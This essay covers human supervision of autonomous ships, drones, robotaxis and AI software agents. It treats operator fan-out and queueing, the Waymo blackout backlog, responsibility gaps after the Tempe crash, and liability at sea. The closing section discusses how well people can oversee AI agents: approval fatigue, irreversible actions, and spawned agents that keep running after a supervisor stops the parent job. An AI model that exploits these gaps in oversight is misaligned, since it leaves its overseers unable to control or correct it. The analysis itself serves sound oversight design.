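*Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* (Porathe, 2022) explains the figure of six ships per operator. The centre's designers, led by Porathe, planned for an operator to spend ten minutes of every hour "virtually onboard" each ship, checking its main readings. Six ships fill the hour and leave no time for an alarm, and Porathe now jokes that the right number is five ships and ten minutes for coffee. Nobody had measured whether an operator could cope with six ships in trouble.

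Under this plan, each ship goes 50 minutes between visits. At 18 knots it covers 15 nautical miles in that time, so the operator can't rely on the visits to catch a sudden danger, though they help the operator stay familiar with the ship. Porathe thinks the number of ships per operator should change with traffic, weather, the ship's technical condition and the operator's experience. Porathe expects boredom to be a bigger problem than overload on quiet days in the open sea.

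The ship and drone results differ mainly because each extra ship gives the supervisor a new situation to understand, with its own traffic, water depth and manoeuvring room. Two ships in trouble also need two different manoeuvres. Wing's pilots watched one area of sky and had one button for everything in it, so an extra drone added little to what they had to follow. If they had needed to choose a landing spot for each drone, the number of drones would probably have mattered a great deal.

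The type of vehicle matters too. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 18 students and researchers monitored a simulated car or drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it. Participants reported more workload and less awareness with the drone, which had 14 possible hazards at three heights, compared with eight on one level for the car. Their awareness ratings improved, without added workload, when they wore a vest that vibrated to show where the danger was.

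Participants watched one vehicle at a time, so the experiment did not test how well someone can supervise a mixture of cars and drones. They also rated themselves, and only had to report hazards, not avoid them. Still, the experiment gives a centre that runs both cars and drones good reason not to assume that supervising five of each is the same as supervising ten cars or ten drones.

### The fan-out estimate

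Robotics researchers have a simple way to put these differences into one sum. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time", which is how long it can work without attention. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used a similar idea to work out the largest number of robots that one person could manage. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, call that number the fan-out. The usual estimate is:

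fan-out = (time an agent can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

If an agent can run for 57 minutes before it needs three minutes of help, the supervisor can help one agent while 57 ÷ 3 = 19 others run, so the fan-out is 20. The formula also explains the Wing result, because the fan-out grows without limit as the intervention time approaches zero, and Wing's pilots spent almost no time on any individual drone.

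The formula assumes that agents need the supervisor one at a time, but real requests bunch together. Twenty agents that each need three minutes an hour would fill the hour exactly only if each one asked just as the supervisor finished with the previous one.

Each agent in this example needs attention 5% of the time. If they run into trouble independently, the chance that two or more of n agents need attention at a given moment is:

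1 − 0.95ⁿ − n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

The second term is the chance that no agent needs help, and the third is the chance that exactly one does. With six agents the result is about 3%, and with twenty it is 26%.

Even these figures are too favorable, because an agent still needs attention while it waits, so the next agent to request help is more likely to face a queue. A standard queueing model can account for this. It assumes that the times vary randomly around averages of 57 and three minutes, and that the supervisor helps one agent at a time.

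| Number of agents | Two or more need attention at once, ignoring queues | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 55 seconds |
| 12 | 12% | 2.9 minutes |
| 20 | 26% | 9.3 minutes |

Masters of ordinary ships recalled having about eight minutes to act in their most stressful emergencies. With twenty agents, the average wait for the supervisor's attention alone is longer than that, even though twenty is a manageable number according to the fan-out formula.

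Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to the estimate and tested the result in a drone simulation. Slides from an MIT course list the three kinds of wait they considered:

- the time a drone waits while the operator understands and solves its problem
- the time it waits while the operator deals with other drones
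- the time the operator takes to respond to a new situation

Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mostly because operators had lost situational awareness. In a highly automated version, where the operator only handled exceptions, the number still fell by 36%. The same reductions would cut a fan-out of 20 to about 7 and 13, respectively. Adams and colleagues describe the older view as a theory from the early 2010s about ground robots, which is not quite right, because this research was on drones, some of them highly automated.

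There is also evidence that the simple estimate is too low. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found in its analysis that the largest manageable team is always at least as large as the fan-out. The team also surveyed much more ground when the person helped the robots according to a better rule than first come, first served. But a survey robot only loses time while it waits for help, whereas a ship heading for a barge could hit it unless the ship's software can keep it safe in the meantime.

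The number of agents one supervisor can safely command depends on how long each agent can operate safely without help after it alerts the supervisor. Porathe's proposed alert display shows the seconds left before the software acts on its own if nobody responds. A supervisor with three alerts could deal with the shortest countdown first, provided the software's own action is sound.

### When hundreds of cars ask at once

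All the calculations so far assume that agents get into trouble independently. Agents that run the same software in the same city often get into trouble together, as Waymo's driverless taxis did in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

Waymo's remote staff answer questions that a car sends when the car's software is uncertain, rather than watching particular cars. The car can reject their advice, so they have less authority than a ship's master or a supervisor with an override. Their advice can still determine what happens. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

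That Saturday, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

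In a filing to its California regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that some traffic lights were out by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual number, and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55. Delays in a queue tend to stay short until requests arrive faster than people can answer them, and then grow quickly.

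Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, though Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of these. More than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The SFCTA also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars.

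Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time, as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one person for about every 43 cars, or somewhat fewer cars in practice, because not all the cars are on the road at once.

This could be ample on a normal day. Suppose each car needs help 1% of the time, which is an invented figure. On average, 30 of the 3,000 cars would need help at once, and if their requests were independent, the chance of more than 70 needing it at once would be less than one in a billion. A large pool of staff can absorb random variation in requests far better than a single supervisor can. But if a tenth of the 829 cars in the blackout area had asked for help at the same moment, part of one city would have produced 83 requests.

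Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, out of caution. The rule was sensible for a small fleet and had worked in smaller power cuts, but with hundreds of cars it helped to block the streets. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the result an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. This separates management from software slightly too sharply, since the software determined when the cars sent requests. But Koopman is right that no single car had to malfunction for the cars' precautionary requests to overwhelm the people answering them.

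A post from Stanford CIS adds that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Freeing one might have required moving another first, which is hard to arrange if remote staff handle each car separately.

Such queues should do less harm in Germany, where the car must make itself safe, so no request to the technical supervisor should be urgent. However, a stopped car that is safe for its passengers can still block an ambulance. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023) tested a workstation for technical supervisors on 34 people with engineering degrees. Participants resolved typical requests quickly and with sufficient awareness, even while doing a memory task that stood in for extra demands such as a second car's request. The result is encouraging for two requests at once, but it is little evidence about how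 a supervisor would handle a hundred.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which signals to the cars there why the lights are off and reduces the number of requests they send. One decision about the region replaces hundreds about single junctions, but the cars then handle more of those junctions without human help. This is a good remedy for power cuts, but a flood or a faulty update would lead to different requests, and there may be no similar setting for those.

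Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 study of waiting times, thinks the episode shows a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. To estimate how many cars one person can help, a regulator would first need to know how often a car requests help and how long a response takes. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say. At a San Francisco hearing in March 2026, Waymo also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had published worldwide totals for both two weeks earlier.

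The figures will matter more as fleets grow. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the fleet at about 4,000 in October 2026 and relays a report that Waymo wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 people on duty. Better software might justify fewer people, but only if the cars also send fewer requests for help during citywide problems.

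### One master and a second ship

Suppose the master of our container ship also commands five others, all crewless, with the same navigation software and the same satellite provider. If the ships' problems arise independently, two or more ships need attention at once about 3% of the time. If the satellite network fails, all six need attention in the same minute, and the master can't reach any of them. If a faulty update makes the software misjudge fishing boats, the master can still reach all six but can't deal with six encounters at once.

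Overriding authority over a fleet is most useful when the master can apply it to every craft at once. Wing's pause button can stop a whole drone fleet this way because drones already in the air finish their deliveries and fly home. A single order is harder to use with ships, since stopping might be safe for a ship in mid-ocean but dangerous for one in a traffic lane. But if the master has approved fallbacks along with each voyage plan, one command could start the right holding action on every ship. The master would then have time to deal with the ships one by one, starting with the one whose holding action will become unsafe soonest.

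A limit on ships per master should therefore depend on how long a ship might wait when several need attention at once. If the last of six ships might wait 40 minutes, each ship needs a fallback state that stays safe for at least 40 minutes in the waters it is crossing. If any ship lacks one, the master has too many ships for that stretch, even if the average workload is low.

Flag states can check this when a centre adds a second ship, which is when chapter 6 of the MASS Code suggests reviewing the original approval. That is a good time to start, because once there are two ships, one may have to wait while the supervisor attends to the other. The same reasoning applies when the centre adds more ships or when its existing ships have a busier route.

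The IMO code also defines a "systemic failure" as one that can arise from "unforeseen interactions or dependencies" between parts of a system, which describes the San Francisco backlog well. But the record that accompanies a ship's safety certificate lists the centres approved for that ship, not the other ships those centres run, so a surveyor would have to check the centre's staffing plan for shared weaknesses. If two ships run by the same centre depend on one satellite network, the centre should rehearse losing both links at once before the second ship sails.

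## Who answers when the person in command could not have acted

When the satellite link dropped and our container ship hit the fishing boat, the master ashore could not see or steer the ship. Under the MASS Code, the master was still responsible for its safe operation. The people on the fishing boat will want to know who is to blame and who will pay, and it is doubtful that the master is the right answer to either question.

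### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed. Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. With an ordinary product, responsibility depends on whether it worked normally. If you burn your house down with a working candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. When a machine keeps learning after it is sold, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. Blaming either would then be unjust, and Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap.

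One of Matthias's examples closely resembles the case of a remotely supervised ship. A technician on Earth steers a Mars rover by radio, with a delay of 20 minutes, and the rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody would blame the technician, and society bears the loss. Now suppose the rover steers itself, using what it has learned about the terrain. If it falls into a hole, the technician gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the program was sound and the rover learned the mistake on Mars.

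The programmer's reply works for that particular fall, but not for the decision to send the rover. Matthias points out that errors are unavoidable in a machine that learns by trial and error. A company that uses such a machine therefore knows the machine will make mistakes, even if nobody can predict which ones, and can choose where to run it and limit the harm a mistake could do. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a product without properly disclosing its dangers.

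Philosophers disagree about how much of the gap remains. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists", who think it cannot be closed, with "deflationists", who think existing institutions can handle it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes the narrower claim that it is hard to blame any one individual for what an AI agent does, which does not rule out blaming several.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, has the opposite worry, that people will blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, partly because the control room had no direct indicator of the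 water level. Early news coverage blamed human error.

Certification can build this kind of blame into the rules. Elish notes that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is formally the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. Similarly, if a flag state approved software that gives 60 seconds' warning, a master at a remote operations centre who needed 90 could look at fault.

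Neves da Luz traces the problem to a capability gap between the master's duty and the information, time, authority and means needed to carry it out. This gap exists before anyone is hurt, so a flag state could find it in a simulator. Neves da Luz suggests that near misses and failed interventions may reveal more about it than routine voyages.

These diagnoses are compatible. Before the collision, the ship had a capability gap, because its master could not command it while the link was down. If the police then charge the master because the master's name is on the paperwork, the master becomes a moral crumple zone. If they see that the master was powerless and find nobody else at fault, there seems to be a responsibility gap. But someone chose the link, the fallback state and the software, so it is too early to conclude that nobody is responsible.

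### Control that begins before the voyage

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a way to look for the person who answers. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, whose critics often demand "meaningful human control" without defining it. In their account, a system can be under such control even when nobody is steering or watching it, but it has to meet two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

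Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and would still respond properly if the facts were different. One system that failed to do this was an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Navigation software could have a similar flaw if it recognised fishing boats by a pattern of lights common in its training data. It might avoid a hundred boats and still turn too late for one with a broken lamp.

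The reasons could come from designers or lawmakers as well as from the master, for instance through the collision regulations. So a ship could refuse a master's order to cut across a fishing boat's bow and still meet the tracking condition.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them accountable for its effects. That person may have acted long before the accident. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is still responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot should check before take-off that the cockpit will allow them to do their duty. If the pilot skips the check and is later "locked in" by the system, responsibility traces back to that omission. If the pilot checked properly and the designers had hidden the problem, responsibility may trace back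 to the designers. Designers therefore also have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

For the container ship, the check would include asking what the software does when the link fails. If the master asked, tested the fallback state in a simulator and approved it for open water, but the shipping company then sent the ship through a crowded fishing ground, the company is mainly responsible. If the master approved the route without asking about the link, the master bears some of the responsibility, even though they could not have acted once the screen went blank.

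A gap can still arise when one party knows the software's limits and another is responsible for the ship. The developer's engineers may know that the software handles boats with broken lamps badly but assume that the master will deal with them. The master accepts responsibility for the ship but thinks the software is better than it is. Neither meets the tracing condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that this leaves a responsibility gap. They recommend better training and a clearer understanding of each person's role, because a master can be named on a certificate without knowing about the software's weakness.

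The account is more useful for designing a centre than for judging an accident, because it leaves open two questions that a court would have to settle. It is enough for someone to be "in the position to understand" the system, but how much a master must understand about a large neural network is unclear. The account also doesn't specify how reliably a system must respond to the relevant reasons.

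### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Vasquez was in the car but had much the same job as a remote supervisor, which was to watch software that usually needed no help and step in when it failed.

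The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the driver:

- About 6 seconds before impact, Vasquez, who had looked away from the road for long periods throughout the trip, looked down again towards a phone that was streaming a television show.
- At 5.6 seconds, the software detected Herzberg. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path.
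- At 1.2 seconds, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften an unavoidable crash, so it relied on the driver.
- At about 1 second, Vasquez looked up.
- At 0.2 seconds, the alarm sounded, according to Streetsblog (2019).
- At 0.02 seconds, Vasquez began to steer. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

The car was only about 11 feet from Herzberg when the alarm sounded, so nobody could have used the warning. Even without it, the NTSB concluded, an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid her or reduce the impact. In its short official summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

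The investigators also faulted Uber. Its software did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The company had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests without fully replacing them. It had also removed a second operator from the car, and it rarely reviewed video of its drivers, though it could. The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", a risk that Uber had not adequately recognised or controlled. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

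Only Vasquez faced prosecution. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked the police to investigate the driver further, as Fortune (2019) reports. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no court decided how much of the harm the company should pay for.

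The Tempe crash is a poor example of a responsibility gap. Pedestrians often cross roads outside crosswalks, and Uber could have planned for that, even though nobody could have predicted that the software would misread this particular woman. The crash fits a capability gap better, though only partly. Vasquez had a windscreen, a brake pedal and more than five seconds, far more than a ship's master has without a link to the ship. She lacked a useful alarm, a colleague and a company that checked whether its drivers were watching.

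Elish, who wrote before the plea, uses the crash as an example of how moral crumple zones form. Within days of the crash, the local police chief had suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The term "moral crumple zone" fits the outcome better than it fits Vasquez's conduct, because a driver who watches television while supervising an experimental car deserves some blame. But it was unfair that prosecutors charged Vasquez, who was distracted throughout the trip, and not Uber, whose decisions had made such distraction more likely.

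### When the manufacturer paid too

A later case about a distracted driver ended differently. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had a foot on the accelerator and was reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

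Part of the difference is that a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty, whereas the Florida jury could divide responsibility by percentage. If Herzberg's family had gone to trial, a jury might have assigned Uber a share. The Florida verdict shows that the company that designed the system can be held partly responsible even when the driver was obviously at fault.

Sometimes the operator escapes blame almost entirely. Elish describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while showing the technician that it had delivered no dose. Patients and families sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish thinks the technicians escaped blame partly because investigators had spent months on the accidents before the public heard of them, and partly because the technicians had no sign of what the machine had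 done except patients' reports of pain.

A master whose link has failed is more like the Therac-25 technician than Vasquez. The case would be much harder if the link had been working and an alarm had sounded 40 seconds before the collision, while the master was busy with another ship. A prosecutor might conclude that the master was careless, when the centre's staffing had made it impossible to pay attention.

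### Who pays for a collision at sea

The MASS Code does not settle liability, although Neves da Luz expects that practice under it may shape what people regard as reasonable. For now, national law determines who is liable, and Soyer and colleagues explain how English law would treat a crewless ship.

In general, anyone claiming for damage after a collision must prove that someone was at fault. Shipowners are liable for the negligence of the master and crew because they employ them, and for their own failings ashore, such as poor training or maintenance. If nobody was at fault, each side bears its own loss, with exceptions such as damage to harbour installations, for which the shipowner must pay regardless. A responsibility gap could therefore leave the fishing boat's owner to pay for its repairs.

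A specialist firm that runs a remote operations centre is normally an independent contractor, and a shipowner isn't usually liable for a contractor's negligence. The owner may therefore not have to pay when a remote operator at a hired centre fails to keep a lookout, though it would have to pay if an officer on the bridge made the same mistake. Soyer and colleagues call this difference an "indefensible anomaly" and want the owner to be liable for the centre's staff too.

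The Code gives little support for avoiding the anomaly by treating the remote operator as crew, as many legal writers do when they interpret the law of the sea. IMO defines "onboard crew" as people physically on board and lists the "remote operator" separately, as someone "employed or engaged" to operate the ship from a centre. That wording covers contractors, but it does not make the shipowner liable for them.

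The fishing boat's owner could still sue the centre. Soyer and colleagues think that a centre has a duty of care while it is steering a ship, and probably some duty to monitor a ship that steers itself if the centre could retake control. But a centre may have few assets, whereas a shipowner has a valuable ship and usually insurance. Claimants can often have a ship arrested as security for their claim, but it is unclear whether they could if a hired centre was at fault.

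Claims for damaged cargo work differently. Under the usual contract terms, the shipping company is liable even when its contractors fail to look after the cargo, but not for mistakes in navigation. If the centre steers badly and ruins the cargo, the cargo's owners may have no claim against the shipping company but a possible claim against the centre. Soyer and colleagues want the centre to have the same defences as the shipping company.

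Shipowners can also cap what they pay for an accident under an international convention, unless they caused the loss intentionally or recklessly, knowing that it would probably result. Soyer and colleagues think that even an owner who failed to install a software update would seldom lose the cap. They believe the centre should be able to use it too, though this is uncertain. The firm that wrote the navigation software cannot, so it could owe more than the company that ran the ship.

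Criminal law can fail to cover a person who commands from a distance, which is the opposite of the weakness in Tempe. One British offence of endangering ships or people applies only if the accused is on board or in the "immediate vicinity" of the ship. A grossly careless master in an office a hundred miles away would probably escape that charge, though other charges, including manslaughter, might still apply.

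### Software as a product

An injured person can also claim under product liability, which does not require proof that the manufacturer was careless. In Britain, the older law that Soyer and colleagues describe covers death and injury from defective physical products. It does not cover software by itself, though faulty software can make the machine that contains it defective.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, however the customer receives it. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so the older rules still cover ships and software sold before then. The developer of our ship's navigation software could be liable alongside the manufacturer of the system that contains it.

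The directive also changes when a manufacturer's responsibility ends. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product was first sold. That defence now fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control. If the developer knew how to fix the problem with broken lamps but never sent the fix, it could not avoid liability on the ground that the ship had left the yard two years earlier.

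The directive protects individuals, not companies, and excludes property used only for professional purposes. An injured fisherman could claim for the injury but not for a working boat or its nets. The directive also applies to the people who make and sell products, so it does little to hold the shipping company responsible for giving one master too many ships. If the collision happened outside Europe, another country's law might apply.

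### What the logs have to show

Most of these questions depend on what the people involved could have known and done at the time. The record-keeping provisions in paragraph II/9.10 of the MASS Code are therefore important, although they don't mention liability. Under them, ships' systems should log enough detail to restore "a complete record" of operations, including remote operations and automated decisions where applicable. Data stored on board should be protected during an accident and recoverable afterwards, and flag states and accident investigators should be able to obtain it on request. All ships under the code should also comply with the SOLAS rules on voyage data recorders.

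After our collision, a good log would show which software version was running, when the link failed, when the software detected the fishing boat, how it classified the boat, and whether it entered a fallback state. An investigator could then tell whether the master had missed a warning or never received one. The log might also show that the developer's last update had made the software slower to turn the vessel.

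A ship's log can leave out much of what happened ashore. If the master was dealing with an engine fire on another ship, the evidence may be in that ship's records or in the centre's staffing plan. The code calls for a record of remote operations, but it doesn't expressly require the centre to log everything on the master's screens or how many other ships needed attention. Without such records, it could look as though an overloaded master was just slow to respond.

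In Tempe, the driver's fault was easy to prove because a camera in the car had filmed Vasquez looking down. The meetings in which Uber decided to remove the second operator were not filmed, so the NTSB had to investigate the company's procedures to establish its failings. Prosecutors do not always have the help of such an investigation.

Whoever holds the data also has an advantage in court. In the Florida case, the plaintiffs' expert recovered crash data from the car's computer after Tesla had said it could not find the data. IMO's minimum of 30 days' storage is too short for most lawsuits, since an injured fisherman may not have hired a lawyer by then. II/9.10 entitles investigators, but not the people who were hurt, to ask for the logs. The new EU directive partly fills this gap by allowing a court to order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the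 court must presume the product defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

### Whether liability should follow the power to prevent harm

Making people liable in proportion to their power to prevent the harm could avoid both scapegoats and uncompensated victims. This fits Matthias's principle that responsibility requires control. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and left the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also changed its software, and told investigators that the new version would have begun braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact, as The Inquirer (2019) reports. Uber could have taken at least the simpler of these measures before the crash.

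The rule would be harder to apply at sea, where several parties could have prevented the collision. The shipping company could have bought a second satellite link, the developer could have corrected the software, and the centre could have assigned the master fewer ships. An injured fisherman might wait years while the parties' lawyers argued over each one's share of liability. With hindsight, it can also seem that almost anyone in the chain could have prevented an accident.

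Companies might give up the power to intervene if having it makes them liable. A developer that becomes liable because it can send updates may stop offering them for older ships. A centre that owes a duty because it can retake control may prefer a contract that only lets it monitor the ship. Either choice would reduce the company's liability but make the ship more dangerous. To discourage this, the law would have to consider the power a company should reasonably have kept as well as the power it had.

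These objections are strongest if the victim has to prove who had what power. The owner could instead pay the victim first, whether the fault lay with its own staff, a hired centre or the software, and then recover a share from the others. Soyer and colleagues propose part of this. They want the owner to answer for the centre's negligence, with the two able to divide the cost. Extending the rule to software errors without negligence would go beyond their proposal. It would be hard on a careful owner, but the owner chose to send the ship to sea without a crew and can insure against the risk more easily than a fisherman can.

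Punishment should depend more strictly on what the individual could have done. A master could deserve punishment for ignoring a clear alarm, or for taking command without asking what happens when the link fails, but one who made the proper checks and then lost the link should not face prosecution for the ten minutes that followed. If the shipping company knew that the link often failed on that route and sent the ship anyway, prosecutors should start with the managers who made that decision.

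## How far this carries to software agents

Suppose the shipping company also uses two AI agents in its office. One buys fuel and books berths, and the other writes and repairs the software that the remote operations centre runs on. Either can start other agents to do part of a job. The company is again the deployer, a firm such as Anthropic or OpenAI is the developer, and an employee at a desk is the supervisor.

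Someone still needs overriding authority over software agents. But most of the evidence so far comes from ships, drones and cars, which differ from software agents in several ways that affect supervision.

| Feature | Crewless ship | Delivery drone | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in which it can do serious harm | Usually minutes | Seconds | Often under a second, though it can wait before acting |
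| Safe stopping point | Depends on traffic and depth | Usually landing or flying home | Common, but not halfway through some jobs |
| Copies | None | Separate aircraft with the same software | As many as the company will pay for |
| What its supervisor sees | Camera, radar and instruments | Position and status | A written log of its actions |
| Someone like a master | Yes, under the MASS Code | A remote pilot, under present American rules | Usually nobody |

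### An agent that can wait

A ship at 18 knots keeps moving while its master decides what to do, but the fuel-buying agent can pause before placing an order and wait overnight for an answer. The fuel will still be for sale in the morning, though the price may have changed. The deployer can therefore often set how long people have to decide by choosing whether the agent must ask first.

The 2.9 minutes that ships' masters said they needed in an emergency are no problem if the agent pauses until its supervisor responds, but they are far too long if it keeps acting. An agent that misreads a price list and places an order every second would place 174 orders in that time. The company could also limit the agent to ten orders an hour, which would cap the damage at ten orders even if the supervisor took an hour to notice. This limit has much the same purpose as slowing a ship down in traffic.

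The measured takeover times are therefore a poor guide to office work, but it still makes sense to add up the time needed to detect a fault, understand it and decide what to do. Detection is again the most worrying step, because a cap or a stop button gives only limited protection against a fault that nobody notices for a month.

### Stopping halfway

A coding agent usually works on a copy of the program, so its supervisor can stop it at almost any moment and lose only some work. Stopping is riskier when the agent is changing a live system. If the supervisor stops it halfway through moving the fleet's maintenance records between databases, some records may end up in both and others in neither. Programmers can prevent this within one database by grouping the changes into a "transaction", so that either all of them take effect or none do, but a ship halfway through a turn has no comparable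 safeguard.

A transaction can't recall a sent email or an order that the fuel supplier has accepted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that such actions are rare. The company used Claude to classify what agents did through its programming interface, and estimated that 0.8% of their actions were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day takes about eight that nobody can undo. Those eight could include anything from a routine email to an order for a year's supply of the wrong fuel, because the percentage doesn't measure how much damage each action does.

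A fallback state is easier to design for most office tasks than for a ship, because the agent can stop, keep its work and ask. The company needs a more careful plan for the few tasks where stopping would leave something broken or where the action can't be undone.

### Fifty copies of the same agent

Unlike a container ship, a coding agent can be copied, and a shipping company can start fifty copies within an hour. The copies share the same faults, so a confusing change to one supplier's website could make them all ask for help at once, much as Waymo's cars did during the blackout in San Francisco.

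Copies also make it harder to define what a supervisor commands. The MASS Code's rule of one master per ship works because everyone agrees what counts as a ship. If the supervisor stops the agent that began a job, the agents it started may carry on, some of them with their own passwords. It may be better to give the supervisor command of the whole job, including every agent that works on it. The supervisor could then end the job by withdrawing the access that all the agents depend on.

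One large advantage of copying is that the company can test an agent far more thoroughly than a ship. It can give a thousand copies the same awkward purchase in a closed test environment and see how many get it wrong. The test purchasing system can also be almost identical to the real one, whereas a ship simulator only imitates the sea.

### What the supervisor and everyone else can see

An office agent does not work in a physical place like a ship's bridge, so its supervisor loses nothing by being elsewhere. Research on what remote operators miss, such as the ship's motion and sound, has little bearing here. The supervisor can read every command the agent ran, a fuller record than a master has of a helmsman's thinking. But a day's log may run to thousands of lines and may not show what the agent was trying to achieve.

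Outsiders can see much less of a software agent than of a ship. A fishing crew can see a container ship coming and call it by radio, but a fuel supplier who receives a strange order may not know that an agent placed it, or whom to phone. One argument for a single named commander was that a coastguard needs somebody to call, and that argument is at least as strong for software.

However, few office agents have anyone like a ship's master. The person who supervises the fuel-buying agent needs no certificate, and no equivalent of SOLAS regulation V/34-1 protects them. If they refuse an order, a manager may approve it from another account. The developers' documents rank the parties whose instructions a model should follow, but they don't identify who is in command within the shipping company.

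### What users approve and when they interrupt

The best figures on how people supervise agents are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other businesses built on its models.

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 93% of these requests, which *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, treats as the main result.

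A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Suppose an agent sends a user 1,000 requests for approval, 20 of them for harmful actions. A careful user might refuse all 20, along with 50 harmless requests that were badly worded or unnecessary. A tired user might refuse 70 at random and catch one or two of the harmful ones. Both would approve 93%. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to plant harmful requests and count how many each user refused.

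Many users stop reviewing individual actions as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions, according to jc-aiwiki, an online reference that summarises Anthropic's study. A turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages.

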